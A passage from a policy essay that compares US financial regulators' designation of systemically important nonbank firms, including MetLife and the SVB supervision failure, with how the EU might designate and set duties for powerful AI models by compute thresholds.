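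Industry groups want the stricter tests back. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA and Trades Support Proposed Interpretive Guidance* calls designation "a tool of last resort". Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other campaign groups, objects that the proposal would make risky companies harder to designate. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) says the council was still working towards a final version in July. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council voted on its budget and earlier minutes at its September meeting, but mentions no vote on the guidance.

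The wording may matter less than either side thinks. The council has not designated a company since MetLife in 2014, although the 2023 version removed most of the obstacles to designation. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial regulators, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Other committees were monitoring the financial system meanwhile, and perhaps no company deserved designation. But a power last used twelve years ago probably does little to deter companies from taking risks.

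### What carries over to AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A bank's size directly affects how much harm it can do, because a larger bank has more depositors to repay and more assets to sell in a panic, whereas training compute affects harm only through a model's capabilities and what people do with them. Regulators can also study a bank's balance sheet and the records of more than 500 banks that failed in the years after 2008. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes for estimating their likelihood. Banking supervisors misjudged SVB despite these advantages, so AI regulators should expect to make more mistakes, whether they presume risk from scale or assess it case by case.

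For the same reason, a requirement to estimate likelihood would be much harder to meet for AI than for insurance. If the European Commission had to show how likely a model was to cause a disaster before designating it, the developer could defeat almost any designation. Requiring the Commission to explain how a model could cause serious harm, and roughly what the resulting duties would cost, would still rule out the weakest cases. The vague criteria in the EU's annex also invite a dispute like MetLife's. The Commission would be wise to say early how it will weigh those criteria, and to promise only analysis it can carry out.

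The American council's record is a reason not to rely on designation to catch efficient models like DeepSeek-V3. Each case takes a lot of work, the company fights hard, and the people designation would protect rarely know a decision is pending. Duties that begin automatically don't depend on an agency's willingness to take on such a case.

When Congress raised the bank threshold, it let the Fed choose the rules for banks between the old threshold and the new one. The Fed chose lighter rules, which took effect slowly as SVB grew. If the EU raised its compute threshold to 10²⁶ operations to spare harmless models, it could keep notification and basic testing for the models in between. AI regulators could also act sooner than the Fed, because they can base duties on planned compute instead of waiting for a year of growth to show up in the accounts.

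Better thresholds would not have helped SVB's examiners, who had already found many of its problems. An AI regulator that reads a worrying test report needs the legal power to order a fix and superiors who will support the order. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that two of the three main US federal bank regulators told their examiners in August to narrow their focus to material financial risks. SVB's bond losses would still qualify, but an examiner may find it harder to act on bad management before it causes losses, when action would do the most good.
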